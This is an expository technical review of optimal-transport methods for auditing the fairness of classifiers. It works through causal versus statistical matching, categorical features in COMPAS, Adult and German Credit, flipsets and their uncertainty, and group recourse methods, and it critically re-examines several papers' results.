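The best argument for requiring a causal model is that statistical matching can't separate the effects of race from other differences between the groups. The squared-term example produces flips through a feature that group membership doesn't affect. A causal model also lets the auditor decide which effects of race should count. Fernandes Machado and colleagues give the example of surgery during childbirth in the US. If Black mothers have less surgery because their babies tend to be smaller, that isn't discrimination by the hospital, and the audit should allow for birth weight. A transport map that changes birth weight along with race would count the difference as discrimination.

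An auditor could avoid this by matching only mothers whose babies have similar weights. The auditor would have to judge that birth weight is a legitimate reason for the difference, but wouldn't need a full set of equations. A causal model requires the same judgement, since an arrow from race to birth weight doesn't show whether a hospital is justified in acting on birth weight.

Black and colleagues defend associational matching because a detailed causal model is often unavailable and a wrong one can mislead. They add that disparate impact law doesn't require a causal relationship with the protected attribute, so a purely causal test could miss legally actionable discrimination. De Lara and colleagues stress that building a causal model requires experts to agree on the graph, the equations and often the distribution of the noise for each dataset. Algorithms can learn graphs from data, but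 the time needed can grow exponentially with the number of variables, and the graph alone doesn't give the equations.

The practical argument for transport is convincing for the law school data, because the linear causal model amounts to adding the difference between the groups' average scores, which an auditor can do without a causal theory. This supports using transport to compare groups, but not to predict what a particular student's scores would have been.

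Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann (2020) raise a deeper objection in *What's Sex Got to Do with Fair Machine Learning?* Causal models assume that one can change a single part of the system and leave the rest intact. A model with an arrow from sex to choice of university department, for example, treats sex as a trait that exists by itself and then produces social effects. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann argue that many of these supposed effects are part of what it means to be a woman or a man in a given society, just as the ball crossing the line is part of what a goal is in football rather than a cause of it. If sex is like that, it isn't a separate cause that can be changed while everything else stays the same.

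The same argument applies to race in the law school models. Kusner and colleagues intend "knowledge" to be what remains of a student once the effects of race are removed. If unequal schooling is part of what race means in the US, it's unclear what that remainder would be, or why it should stay the same when race changes.

Defenders of causal models can reply that some narrower changes are well defined. An auditor can change the race recorded in a file, or a researcher can change the name on a CV, without deciding what race is. In Fernandes Machado and colleagues' law school model, changing only the race field raised Black students' average prediction by 22 points. But this change misses the part of the gap that comes through GPA and LSAT.

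Transport doesn't change anyone's race, so Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection doesn't affect its calculations. An auditor can report that the model favours white students over Black students who hold a similar position within their own group, without claiming that a Black student would have become one of those white students had their race been different. But someone still has to decide which features make two students similar. If race is partly made up of differences in schooling, an auditor who treats GPA as a neutral measure of similarity is already taking a position on what race is.

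## Court, income and credit records: categorical features and limited samples

Court, census and credit records consist mostly of categories and counts. A criminal charge is either a misdemeanour or a felony, and prior convictions are counted in whole numbers, whereas GPAs and LSAT scores can rise by small amounts. Researchers have tried optimal transport on three such datasets: COMPAS, Adult and German Credit, which describes 1,000 applicants for loans at a German bank. The data are old, with Adult coming from the 1994 US census and the COMPAS scores from 2013 and 2014, so the audits described here provide little evidence about today's courts and lenders.

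### Identical people who need different counterparts

A transport map gives people with identical features the same counterpart. Suppose the only feature is housing. In group 0, 60% rent and 40% own their home, while group 1 is split equally. One in six of group 0's renters must be matched with an owner in group 1, but a map must match all of the renters with owners or none of them, so no exact map exists. A coupling can match every renter with an owner with probability 1/6 and with a renter with probability 5/6.

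Adding a continuous feature such as income makes exact maps possible again, because a map can then move the renters with the highest incomes and leave the rest. Brenier's theorem still doesn't apply, since the records lie on two separate lines, one for renters and one for owners, instead of filling the space. The optimal coupling may therefore split a single person between counterparts.

To find that coupling for n people in one group and m in the other, the auditor solves a linear programme. The unknown πᵢⱼ is the share of the population that goes from person i to person j, and cᵢⱼ is the cost of that match:

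minimise Σ cᵢⱼπᵢⱼ, with πᵢⱼ ≥ 0, Σⱼ πᵢⱼ = 1/n and Σᵢ πᵢⱼ = 1/m.

Take three defendants in group 0 and two in group 1. The cost is the squared difference in prior convictions, plus 2 if the charges differ. The cheapest plan is:

| Group 0 | To D (0 priors, misdemeanour) | To E (3 priors, felony) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A (1 prior, felony) | 1/3 | 0 |
| B (2 priors, misdemeanour) | 1/6 | 1/6 |
| C (4 priors, felony) | 0 | 1/3 |

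Each person in group 0 carries a third of the weight and each person in group 1 carries half, so at least one person's weight must be split. For A, the transport cost to E is 1 higher than to D. For B it is 1 lower, and for C it is 17 lower. The optimal plan therefore sends all of A's weight and half of B's to D.

If a classifier labels everyone with three or more priors as high risk, B's counterpart has a 50% chance of getting the opposite label. The label therefore changes for 1/6 of the group, which equals the gap between the two groups' high-risk rates, 1/3 and 1/2.

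If the weight on a difference in charge rises from 2 to anything above 3, A and B swap roles, so B goes entirely to D and A is split. The flipset still contains 1/6 of the group, but the person in it is different.

### What it costs to change a category

Few auditors deliberately set the distance between categories, which usually follows from how they turn categories into numbers. One-hot coding makes a column for each category and puts a 1 in the person's column and a 0 in the rest. Changing category alters two columns by 1 each, which adds 2 to the squared distance. Every pair of categories is equally far apart, so "separated" is as far from "divorced" as from "never married". If the analyst drops one column, as people often do for regressions, a change to or from that category adds only 1.

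Standardising the columns has a much larger effect. A column for a category with share q has a standard deviation of √(q(1 − q)), so moving someone from a category with share q to one with share r now costs

1/(q(1 − q)) + 1/(r(1 − r)).

With standardised one-hot columns, the squared distance between two categories is about 8 if their shares are 50% and 40%, but about 105 if their shares are 50% and 1%, roughly the same as a difference of ten standard deviations in income. In the example with five defendants, standardising both features increases the squared distance added by a different charge from 2 to about 17, in units of squared priors, so A replaces B in the flipset.

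Si, Murthy and colleagues (2021), in *Testing Group Fairness via Optimal Transport Projections*, suggest a transport cost that adds a fixed penalty δ whenever the categorical features differ. One advantage is that someone must choose δ openly. But they apply the same δ whether one categorical feature differs or five do, so an auditor with many categorical features would probably want a separate penalty for each.

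### Adult and COMPAS with exact couplings

Solving the programme takes on the order of (n + m)nm log(n + m) steps, and the table of matches has nm cells. About a third of the people in the Adult training data are women, so the table for that data has roughly 240 million cells. At least one optimal plan has fewer than n + m nonzero cells, so De Lara and colleagues store only those. If every feature is categorical, the auditor can also merge identical records and give the merged record more weight.

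They used the couplings to train logistic regressions, adding a penalty for the squared difference between matched people's predictions.

| Data | Groups | Prediction | People | Feature columns | Training set | Test set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adult | Women and men | Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | 35 | 32,724 | 16,118 |
| COMPAS | Black and white | Reoffending | 6,150 | 6 | 4,120 | 2,030 |

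They tried eleven penalty weights on ten random splits of each dataset, and computed a separate coupling for the test set. Since a person can have several counterparts, they counted the person as equally treated if counterparts with at least 90% of the person's weight got the same decision. This rule is strict for women in Adult. Because the dataset has about two men for every woman, a woman typically has two or three counterparts, and a different decision for one of them usually means she doesn't count as equally treated.

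Heavier penalties raised the share of people who passed and lowered accuracy on both datasets. They also tended to narrow the gap between the groups' rates. The method of Zafar and colleagues, which targets the gap directly, lost less accuracy in reaching the same parity, but the transport penalty was better at treating matched people alike. Each method performed better on the measure it was designed for, so an auditor can't use this comparison to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

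### Matching people by their scores

Kwegyir-Aggrey, Santorella and Brown (2021), in *Everything is Relative*, match people by a model's outputs instead of their features. Their motivating example is a college that admits 25% of applicants from each of two schools. It gives every applicant from School A a 25% chance, but admits the top quarter of School B for certain and rejects the rest. Turning School A's chances into School B's means raising a quarter of them by 0.75 and lowering the others by 0.25, so the average change, or transport distance, is 0.375. The auditor needs the probabilities to detect this difference, because the distance between the schools' yes-or-no decisions is zero.

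The COMPAS audit covered 6,172 defendants in Broward County, Florida, of whom 3,175 were Black and 2,103 white. It used two logistic regressions, one fitted to actual re-arrests within two years and the other to COMPAS's predictions, so each defendant had two probabilities. It then coupled the distributions of these two probabilities and measured "bias" as the average distance between a person's features and those of their counterparts, added up over each subgroup.

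The bias score was 5.88% higher for high-risk than for low-risk Black defendants. Among white defendants, it was 4.92% higher for the low-risk group. The coupling matched 48.3% of high-risk Black defendants to low-risk white defendants. Kwegyir-Aggrey and her co-authors read these results as confirming ProPublica's finding that COMPAS overstated the risk of Black defendants and understated that of white defendants. When they trained a classifier on the COMPAS labels with an equal-opportunity constraint, the coupling matched more people to others in the same risk class.

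It is unclear how reliable these figures are. Because each score is a sum of distances, a subgroup with 6% more members than another scores 6% higher even if the members of both are equally far from their counterparts. Defendants with the same criminal history get the same probability, so the solver can swap their counterparts and still have an optimal coupling, and a swap can change a counterpart's race. ProPublica had found the pattern by comparing error rates, which does not require a coupling.

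Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues trained a logistic regression on German Credit without age or sex, then coupled the people it classed as bad risks with those it classed as good ones. Among those classed as bad risks, the coupling matched 69.85% of the younger men, 66% of the younger women and 63.21% of the older women with men aged 25 or over. The paper presents this as a sign of discrimination by age and sex. But about 69% of the applicants are men, most of them over 25, so pairing people at random would probably give similar figures.

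They also moved each bad risk's changeable features, such as savings and credit history, towards the average of their counterparts' features. Moving them a quarter of the way turned 5.45% of the bad risks into good risks, and moving them all the way turned 38.64%. But averaging one-hot columns can produce an applicant with 60% of one type of savings account and 40% of another. An applicant couldn't follow that advice, and the classifier's training data contained no such record.

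### Entropic and unbalanced shortcuts

Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues suggest entropic transport for larger datasets. It adds ε Σ πᵢⱼ log πᵢⱼ to the total cost, which rewards plans that spread people out. The solution has the form

πᵢⱼ = uᵢ exp(−cᵢⱼ/ε) vⱼ,

and a computer can find the factors u and v by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns until they have the right sums. This is much faster than the linear programme, but every cell is now positive, so everyone is partly matched with everyone else. De Lara and colleagues avoided it because they couldn't store the full table efficiently, and they call the resulting counterparts "blurry".

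The blur creates false flips. Suppose two groups are identical, with half of each renting and half owning, and the classifier accepts only owners. Changing category costs 2. The exact coupling moves nobody, but the entropic one flips a share of

exp(−2/ε) / (1 + exp(−2/ε)).

That is 2% of people for ε = 0.5, 12% for ε = 1 and 27% for ε = 2. The flips in the two directions cancel, so the average change is still exactly zero and does not reveal them. An auditor who uses entropic transport should repeat the audit with smaller values of ε until the flipset stops shrinking.

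Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues propose unbalanced transport so that outliers and members of unevenly represented subgroups don't all need a counterpart. This has the opposite side effect, because a low penalty for leaving people out can hide real flips and the gap between the groups, as with the unbalanced plans for Gaussian clusters.

With standardised one-hot columns, people in rare categories are the hardest to match, so they tend to drop out of the matching first, though they may be the people an auditor most needs to examine. An audit that leaves people out should report how many there were, who they are and what decisions they got.

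### Turning categories into probabilities

A newer method, from *Optimal Transport on Categorical Data for Counterfactuals*, trains a model to predict a person's category from their other features, then replaces the category with the predicted probabilities. For a woman in German Credit who borrowed for equipment, the loan purpose becomes the vector (11% car, 79% equipment, 9% other). Such vectors vary continuously, so the auditor can transport them without setting a penalty for each change of category.

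The paper offers two ways to do this. One takes logarithms of ratios between the probabilities and applies the Gaussian formula to the results. The other, called Dirichlet transport after a standard distribution for vectors of shares, solves the linear programme with the cost

c(x, y) = log((1/d) Σ yᵢ/xᵢ) − (1/d) Σ log(yᵢ/xᵢ),

where d is the number of categories. This cost depends on relative changes. With two categories, raising a probability from 1% to 2% costs about 300 times as much as raising one from 50% to 51%. No closed formula for the optimal map is available, even between two Dirichlet distributions.

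Dirichlet transport matched the woman who borrowed for equipment to three men, with weights of 0.453, 0.094 and 0.453. The first and third had also borrowed for equipment, so her counterpart most likely did too. Equipment was also the most likely purpose under the Gaussian version, with a probability of 70%.

Marital status in Adult is a harder test, because 62% of the men are married but only 14% of the women. With the Gaussian version and a fairly accurate prediction model, the transported women were on average 67% married, 25% never married and 8% separated, compared with 62%, 27% and 12% of the men. A cruder prediction model gave a closer fit. The researchers suspect this is because accurate models push many probabilities close to 0 or 1, where the Gaussian assumption is poor.

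The first step is a bigger weakness than the transport itself, because it can lose a person's actual category. In one of the paper's examples, the simplest model gave someone who had borrowed for a car a 41% probability of "car" and 42% of "equipment". Converting back to the most likely category would change this person's loan from car to equipment before any transport. That rule can also distort the group's shares. For example, if every transported woman had the vector (62%, 27%, 12%), all of them would become married. Drawing each category at random from the probabilities keeps the group's shares right, but it makes each person's counterpart random.

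*Do Fair Models Reason Fairly?* (2026) uses a simpler method for credit decisions. It matches each applicant with the nearest members of the other group who have similar finances and the same label, and doesn't claim that the matches are causal counterfactuals. Nearest-neighbour matching can use some people many times and ignore others, so the matched people may not follow the other group's distribution. The net number of decisions that flip between applicants and their matches may therefore not equal the gap in approval rates.

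### Finding a counterpart for a new applicant

A coupling gives counterparts only to the people in the sample. De Lara, González-Sanz and Loubes (2021), in *A Consistent Extension of Discrete Optimal Transport Maps for Machine Learning Applications*, show how to extend it to anyone else when the two samples have the same size. Let yᵢ be the counterpart of person xᵢ. A second linear programme looks for numbers ψᵢ that make the margin ε as large as possible, subject to

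xᵢ · (yᵢ − yⱼ) ≥ ψᵢ − ψⱼ + 2ε for all i ≠ j.

A new applicant x is then assigned the yᵢ with the highest value of x · yᵢ − ψᵢ. This rule divides feature space into regions, each with a single counterpart, so the counterpart changes abruptly at the borders. A final step smooths these changes without altering the counterpart of anyone in the original sample.

Building the extension takes about n³ steps, the same order as the original matching, and requires no tuning. Mapping each new applicant then requires solving a small optimisation problem. Unlike FlipTest's GAN, the extended map is guaranteed to approach the true optimal map as the samples grow, provided that the source group has a positive density on a convex region. The flipset and the transparency report then also approach their true values for any classifier whose decision boundary has zero probability.

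Categorical features don't have a density, so the guarantee doesn't cover them. The smoothing also places some new applicants between several real people, which again produces records that are part felony and part misdemeanour. For such data, an auditor could add the new applicant to the sample and solve the programme again.

The paper also corrects a weakness in the transparency report. In its example, the groups are Gaussian distributions centred at (−2, −1) and (2, 1), and the classifier accepts anyone whose second feature is above zero. Each person differs from their counterpart by exactly (4, 2), so the report ranks the first feature highest even though the classifier ignores it. The correction subtracts the average difference for the whole group from the average for the flipset. Here the result is zero for both features, correctly indicating that the report contains no information about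 the classifier.

### How uncertain the flipset is

Estimated maps improve slowly with more data when there are many continuous features. Among n people spread over d features, the distance to the nearest neighbour shrinks only as n^(−1/d). With more than four features, the transport distance between a sample and its population generally shrinks at the same rate. Halving that distance takes 2^d times as much data, or 256 times as much for eight features. Methods that assume a smooth map can do better, but the map may not be smooth when the groups are made of separate clusters.

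Quadrupling the data halves the error in acceptance rates, however many features there are. With 1,000 people in each group and rates near 50%, the gap between the groups' rates has a standard error of 2.2 percentage points. An exact coupling of the samples reproduces the observed gap, so the net flips are just as precise, even when most of the individual pairs are unreliable.

The total number of flips is less reliable because sampling error pushes it upwards. Suppose two groups of 1,000 come from the same population, and the classifier accepts half of that population. The true optimal map moves nobody, but the numbers accepted in the two samples will differ by about 18 on average, so at least that many people must flip. With several features, poor matches add more flips in both directions.

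A bootstrap gives a rough interval for the flipset's size. The auditor resamples each group with replacement, recomputes the scaling, coupling and flipset, repeats this perhaps 1,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the flipset sizes. This shows how much the size varies but doesn't remove its upward bias. To estimate the bias, the auditor can shuffle the group labels and repeat the audit. Any flips that remain are due to chance, since the shuffled groups come from the same population.

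Keeping the map fixed and resampling only the people saves time but understates the error. For the Chicago audit, it would give an interval of about 2.9% to 3.3% for the share of Black subjects who flipped. The reverse map implied a gap of 4.9 points, so the error in the maps was far larger than this interval indicates.

More data can't remove all the uncertainty, because different causal models can fit the same data. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (Rho, Zhang and Bareinboim, 2025) therefore calculates bounds on measures of counterfactual fairness instead of single values, using a Bayesian method applied to COMPAS scores by race, age and sex. Reporting a wide range is more honest than reporting a single number when the data can't narrow the range further.

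### Testing the gap instead of the pairs

The test by Si and colleagues uses transport to measure how far the data are from the nearest distribution under which the classifier would be fair, rather than to match one group with the other. The transport can change people's features but not their group or true outcome.

Suppose a classifier accepts 36 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, and the criterion is demographic parity. Four people have to cross the decision boundary, either rejected women or accepted men. The test finds the four closest to the boundary and adds up their distances. For a single criterion like this, the sum can be computed just by sorting people by distance.

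Even if the classifier is fair in the population, a sample of N people will typically show a gap by chance. Moving roughly √N of them a distance of about 1/√N each can close it. For large N, the total distance then approximately follows a scaled chi-squared distribution, and the auditor rejects fairness if the observed total is improbably large. The theory requires a smooth density of people near the decision boundary. One continuous feature that the classifier uses can be enough to provide it, but a dataset of only categories and counts can't.

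Si and colleagues compared an ordinary support vector machine (SVM), a standard classifier, with a fairer method by Donini and colleagues. They randomly split each dataset 1,000 times and tested for equal true positive rates at the 5% level. Welch's test is the usual test for a difference between two averages.

| Data | Classifier | Rejected by transport test | Rejected by Welch's test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
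| COMPAS | Ordinary SVM | 100% | 100% |
| COMPAS | Donini and colleagues | 16.6% | 16.1% |
| Arrhythmia | Ordinary SVM | 68.4% | 76.1% |
| Arrhythmia | Donini and colleagues | 11.6% | 14.0% |
| Drug | Ordinary SVM | 30.1% | 35.5% |
| Drug | Donini and colleagues | 21.6% | 23.0% |

The two tests give very similar results, so the transport test seems to add little when there is only one gap to test. Its advantage is that it can test several gaps at once, as equalized odds requires. On COMPAS, the transport test rejected equalized odds for the ordinary SVM in every split and for the fairer method in 21.7% of splits.

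An earlier version in *A Statistical Test for Probabilistic Fairness* (Taskesen, Blanchet and colleagues, 2020) compares the groups' predicted probabilities instead of the decisions they receive. Si and colleagues point out that a developer can pass it by shrinking every probability towards 50%. This nearly closes the gap in probabilities, but everyone stays on the same side of the cutoff and so gets the same decision.

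Neither test measures the flipset, but the transport test identifies the people whose decisions would flip with the smallest change in their features, and shows how far each is from the decision boundary.

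## Moving a rejected group across the decision boundary

A fairness test only has to move the few people closest to the decision boundary, whereas recourse has to get everyone the classifier rejects accepted. Valero-Leal and colleagues look for the smallest shift that does this for a whole group while limiting how much the group's shape may change. Those limits matter a great deal if an auditor wants to compare how far each group must move to be accepted.

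### Separate moves and their side effects

Let x₁, …, xₙ be the features of the group's members, s(x) the classifier's score for the favourable decision, and α the score they need. Without any limits, the problem is to choose new features xᵢ′ that

minimise (1/n) Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ′‖², with s(xᵢ′) > α for every i.

Each person's move is independent of the others', so moving the group splits into n separate problems. If the classifier is linear, each person takes the shortest route to the boundary, and the whole group ends up on it. Valero-Leal and colleagues give the example of a housing market, where this kind of advice sends every buyer to the nearest affordable house.

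They prevent this by limiting how far apart or close together any two people can end up:

(1/k)‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖ ≤ ‖xᵢ′ − xⱼ′‖ ≤ K‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖.

K limits stretching and k limits compression, and both are at least 1. With K = k = 2, the distance between two people can at most double or halve.

For a linear classifier, only the compression limit affects the separate moves. Moving two people to their nearest points in a region with a flat edge never pushes them further apart, so separate moves already satisfy every stretching limit. An earlier group method by Carrizosa, Ramírez-Ayerbe and Romero Morales limits only stretching, so it should give the same answer as separate moves.

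The compression limit makes the problem non-convex, and therefore much harder to solve. In a convex problem, the average of two permitted solutions is also permitted, and a solver can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally best. If one solution puts Ann two units to the left of Beth and another puts her two units to the right, both may be permitted, but their average puts them in the same place, which the limit forbids.

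The limits are also looser than they look when there are many features. Valero-Leal and colleagues prove that the density around a person can rise by a factor of up to k^d, where d is the number of features. With k = 2 and ten features, that factor is 1,024.

### Maps that make the problem convex

Valero-Leal and colleagues replace the separate move for each member with one affine map, Ax + b, for the whole group. The number of unknowns no longer grows with the group's size, and the map can be applied to anyone who joins later to find their counterpart.

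The problem is still non-convex if A can be any matrix. Leaving everyone in place and reflecting the group both preserve all distances, but the average of these two maps flattens the group. Requiring A to be symmetric with no negative eigenvalues rules out the reflection. The two limits then require every eigenvalue of A to lie between 1/k and K, which is a convex condition. When K = k = 1, A must be the identity matrix, so everyone moves by the same amount in the same direction.

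The Gaussian version solves for the target's mean and covariance, with the Gaussian distance formula as its objective. It is the same problem as the symmetric affine version if it uses the sample's own mean and covariance and has to get the same people accepted, because the average squared distance of an affine map depends only on the group's mean and covariance.

Two simpler Gaussian versions restrict the target's shape. One keeps the axes of the group's ellipse and changes only the spread along each. The other multiplies the whole covariance matrix by a single number h, so that A = √h I and the cost is

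‖μ₁ − μ₀‖² + (√h − 1)² tr(Σ₀).

The paper's appendix proves this formula, but the theorem in the main text has a plus sign before the trace where there should be a multiplication sign. For example, if the mean moves by 3, the trace is 4, and all distances halve (h = 1/4), then the correct cost is 9 + 0.25 × 4 = 10, while the main text's formula gives 13.25. The error could also change the solution, because the trace becomes a constant and shrinking a widely spread group adds no more to the cost than shrinking a compact one.

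The table shows what each version involves for a linear classifier, with an example of 200 people and ten features.

| Version | Unknowns | Convex with both limits? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Separate moves | 2,000 | No |
| Any affine map | 110 | No |
| Symmetric affine map, no negative eigenvalues | 65 | Yes |
| Affine map that rescales each feature | 20 | Yes |
| Gaussian | 120 | Yes |
| Gaussian, same axes | 20 | Yes |
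| Gaussian, one scale | 11 | Yes |
| Mixture of three Gaussians | 360 | Yes |

Convexity also depends on the classifier. If the classifier is linear, the constraint that everyone is accepted is a set of linear inequalities in A and b. A neural network generally makes this constraint nonlinear, so none of these versions is guaranteed to be convex.

### Clusters that keep their weights

The mixture version gives each cluster its own affine map. It pairs each source cluster with one target cluster of the same weight and takes the weighted sum of the pairs' Gaussian costs. The optimisation creates the target clusters, so it can copy the source weights. There is no second group, so the one-to-one pairing can't hide a difference in weights between groups.

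The distortion limits are harder to apply to several maps at once. Valero-Leal and colleagues apply them to each cluster's map and to the weighted average of all the maps, but clusters can still land on top of each other. Suppose two equal clusters are centred at −5 and 5, and their maps shift them by +5 and −5. Each map preserves distances, and so does their average, which leaves every point in place. Yet both clusters end up centred at zero.

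### Results for 300 groups

Valero-Leal and colleagues tested the maps on 15 datasets with only numerical features, such as credit records and California house prices. They trained a logistic regression on 80% of each dataset and used k-medoids, a clustering method, to divide the rest into ten groups for each of the two labels. That gave 300 groups, each with 20 to 200 members. The target was a probability above 80% for the opposite label. Half of the groups therefore moved in each direction, so "rejected" describes them only loosely.

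Each map was learned from 90% of a group and applied to the remaining 10%, rotating until everyone had been left out once. The methods that move each person separately were evaluated only on the people they were fitted to.

The more flexible maps had only slightly higher transport costs than separate moves. In 90% of the experiments, the symmetric affine and full Gaussian maps had less than 1.7 times the transport cost of the lowest-cost method. With a loose limit of K = k = 5, their transport cost was on average less than 1.1 times that of separate moves. The Gaussian map with one scale had the highest transport cost.

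Validity, the share of unseen members who reached the target, was high for all the maps but fell as the limits loosened. The one-scale map's validity stayed close to 100% throughout. This makes sense because a map that can't compress the group much has to push most people well past the boundary, which leaves a margin for new members.

The map's main advantage here is that it controls the group's shape. It also handles new members, but this is less of an advantage than it seems, because for a linear classifier a one-line formula gives anyone's shortest path to the boundary.

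The fairest comparison is with separate moves under both limits. At the strictest setting, K = k = 1.01, the solver failed to converge for about 35% of groups. Where it did converge, it found solutions with a lower transport cost than any of the maps, as Valero-Leal and colleagues acknowledge. A solution always exists, since moving everyone far enough in the same direction satisfies the limits, but the problem is hard and the solver had a time limit of 30 minutes.

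The maps were also much faster. In 80% of the experiments, the simplest maps took up to 1.4 times as long as the fastest method, the three-cluster mixture up to 105 times, and separate moves under both limits up to almost 60,000 times.

In another experiment, an evolutionary search had to reduce cost and distortion together without access to the classifier's coefficients. The maps did better than separate moves, and the simplest maps did best. But the hidden classifier was still a logistic regression, so the results are limited evidence about neural networks or decision trees.

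### Comparing the cost of recourse between groups

The groups in these experiments came from clustering people with similar features. Nobody compared women with men or one race with another, so the experiments were not a demographic audit.

An auditor could use the method to check for group disparities by fitting a separate map to the rejected members of each demographic group. The classifier, required score, feature units and distortion limits would have to be the same for every group. The auditor would then apply each map to rejected members left out of the fitting and compare the average transport cost and validity across groups. A group does not have easier recourse if its map has a low average cost but often fails to produce the required score.

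The result can depend heavily on the limits. Suppose the only feature is a score, and three rejected applicants in each group fall short of the cutoff by these amounts:

- Group A: 1, 1, 1
- Group B: 0, 1, 2

An applicant with a shortfall of 0 is at the cutoff and needs only a negligible improvement. The average shortfall is 1 in both groups.

| How people move | Average cost, group A | Average cost, group B |
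| --- | --- | --- |
| Separately, plain distance | 1 | 1 |
| Separately, squared distance | 1 | 1.67 |
| One affine map that may halve distances, squared distance | 1 | 2.42 |
| One common shift, squared distance | 1 | 4 |

If each person in group B moves separately, the squared costs are 0, 1 and 4, which average 1.67. A common shift must be large enough for the person furthest from the boundary, so everyone moves by 2, at a squared cost of 4 each. If the map may halve the distances between people, the three people move by 1, 1.5 and 2.

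The same applicants and classifier can show no disparity or a fourfold one, depending on whether rejected applicants move separately or all shift by the same amount. When they move separately, the average squared distance moved equals the squared average shortfall plus the variance of the shortfalls. Under a common shift, it equals the square of the largest shortfall, so a single person can determine the group's result.

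Using the largest shortfall also penalises big groups. If shortfalls follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the largest one averages 3.6 among 20 people and 5.9 among 200. An auditor who compared a minority of 20 with a majority of 200 would find a disparity even if both groups came from the same population. Drawing samples of equal size would avoid this, and requiring the map to work for 90% of each group instead of everyone would greatly reduce it.

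Moving each person separately seems the better starting point for measuring disparity, because it shows the least that each person has to change to cross the decision boundary. The size of a single shift applied to the whole group is relevant if an institution would give everyone the same advice.

### FACEGroup: recourse in small, feasible steps

*FACEGroup* (Fragkathoulas, Papanikou and colleagues, 2025) audits demographic groups by their recourse. It searches the data for a few accepted people who can serve as targets for many rejected ones, and any number of people can share a target. The method doesn't use optimal transport.

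The method starts with a graph whose nodes are people. An arrow runs from one person to another if the change between them is small and breaks no rules. For example, age can't fall and race can't change. A rejected person has feasible recourse if a chain of arrows leads to someone the classifier accepts. Because some features can't change, the graph splits into disconnected parts, which Fragkathoulas and colleagues treat as subgroups.

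They then measure:

- the smallest number of targets that gives every rejected person in the group a feasible one
- the largest distance that anyone has to move to reach a target
- the share of the group that a given number of targets can cover within a given distance
- how often each feature differs between people and their nearest target

Their main audit used a classifier made of boosted decision trees on the Adult census data. The women needed nine targets and a largest distance of 0.93, while the men needed 12 targets and a distance of 1.04. (Every feature runs from 0 to 1.) Fragkathoulas and colleagues conclude that men have a harder time reaching full coverage. But their figures for partial coverage show almost no difference:

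| Share of group covered | Largest distance, women | Largest distance, men |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 25% | 0.14 | 0.12 |
| 50% | 0.22 | 0.20 |
| 75% | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| 100% | 0.55 | 1.40 |

The disparity comes entirely from the last quarter of each group. (The distances for full coverage also differ from the earlier 0.93 and 1.04. A larger number of targets could explain the lower figure for women, but not the higher one for men. An approximate search algorithm might.)

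Group size may explain much of the result. The published coverage percentages are consistent with groups of 65 women and 438 men, and both the number of targets and the largest distance tend to rise with group size. Fragkathoulas and colleagues note that the largest subgroups have the highest burden.

The audit also includes only people who have at least one feasible target, so it leaves out those with no route to acceptance, who have the worst recourse of all. An auditor should report the share of each group left out this way before any transport costs.

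In both sexes, the subgroup that the paper labels as Black had the highest burden. The three subgroups of women are labelled Black, American Indian or Eskimo, and Asian or Pacific Islander. None is labelled white, although white people are a large majority in Adult. The labels may therefore be wrong, which makes the racial findings hard to rely on.

Nearly all subgroups often needed a higher age to cross the decision boundary. Relationship status often had to change for women but rarely for men, whose targets more often differed in education and occupation. This suggests the classifier relies heavily on marriage when it predicts women's incomes.

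Men needed at least as many targets as women in all six datasets that Fragkathoulas and colleagues divided by sex. The largest distance was greater for women in three datasets and for men in the other three. In Californian census data from 2023, men needed 75 targets and women 58, but the largest distance was 1.85 for women and 1.05 for men. An auditor who reported only one of these measures could name either sex as disadvantaged, depending on which one they chose.

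### Choosing the outputs instead of the decision

*Distributional Counterfactual Explanations With Optimal Transport* (You, Cao and colleagues, 2025) lets the user choose a target distribution of model outputs. A bank might ask how its applicants would have to differ for their predicted risks to follow a chosen low-risk distribution.

The method searches for a set of records that meets two conditions with high confidence:

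SW²(new records, real records) < Uₓ

W₂²(new outputs, chosen outputs) < U_y.

SW is the sliced Wasserstein distance, which projects the records onto many random directions, matches them by rank along each one and averages the squared distances. The user sets the limits Uₓ and U_y. The algorithm changes the records in small steps, giving more weight to whichever condition is further from being met.

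In one test, You and colleagues took 100 applicants from the German Credit data and lowered their average predicted risk from 31.3% to 17.5%, with only modest changes in the distribution of each feature. The new records showed that, oddly, larger loans lowered the model's predicted risk for young applicants. According to You and colleagues, this happened because many young people in the data had small loans and a high-risk label, and the model linked the risk to loan size instead of age.

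On HELOC, a set of American credit records, the method of You and colleagues changed the records so that a neural network gave the desired output for 98% of them. A method that moves every record in the same direction by different amounts achieved this for 96%, but its changed records were about 40 times as far from the originals in transport distance. This second method took five seconds, compared with more than ten minutes for the first.

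The published formula for their confidence limits bounds a squared distance by averaging differences between quantiles without squaring them. This is harmless for probabilities, which never differ by more than 1, but can make the limit too low for features whose values differ by more.

A bigger obstacle to using the method for recourse is that both conditions compare whole sets of records and ignore which record belongs to which person. If two applicants swapped all their features, the distance between the old and new sets of records would be zero. An individual's risk can also rise while the group reaches the chosen pattern. You et al. find signs of this reshuffling in heart disease data, where people mostly stayed close to their original features but their ranking by risk changed.

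*DISCOVER* solves the same problem without the model's gradients, so it also works for decision trees. It proposes many candidate sets of records, keeps the best and repeats. It can restrict the changes to the few people who contribute most to the mismatch, which makes the result easier to read but leaves the rest of the group without a recommendation.

### When everyone follows the advice

*Collective Counterfactual Explanations via Optimal Transport* (Ehyaei, Shirali and Samadi, 2024) focuses on crowding. If thousands of rejected applicants all move just past the boundary, they may compete with each other for the same loans. There may also have been few people in that region before the move, perhaps because its combination of features is hard to achieve.

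They solve this by taking the target from people who are already accepted. They choose a strip just beyond the boundary, wide enough to contain a share δ of the population, and use the distribution of the people in it as the target. They then use ordinary optimal transport to map the rejected group to this target. Unlike Valero-Leal and colleagues, they fix the target before looking for the map.

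This spreads the newcomers realistically, but the strip still becomes more crowded. In Ehyaei and colleagues' main simulation, half of the population is rejected and the strip contains 20%. If everyone followed the advice, the strip would contain 70%, and every part of it would be 3.5 times as crowded. Ehyaei and colleagues use artificial data with two features in their simulations and leave the choice of δ to future work.

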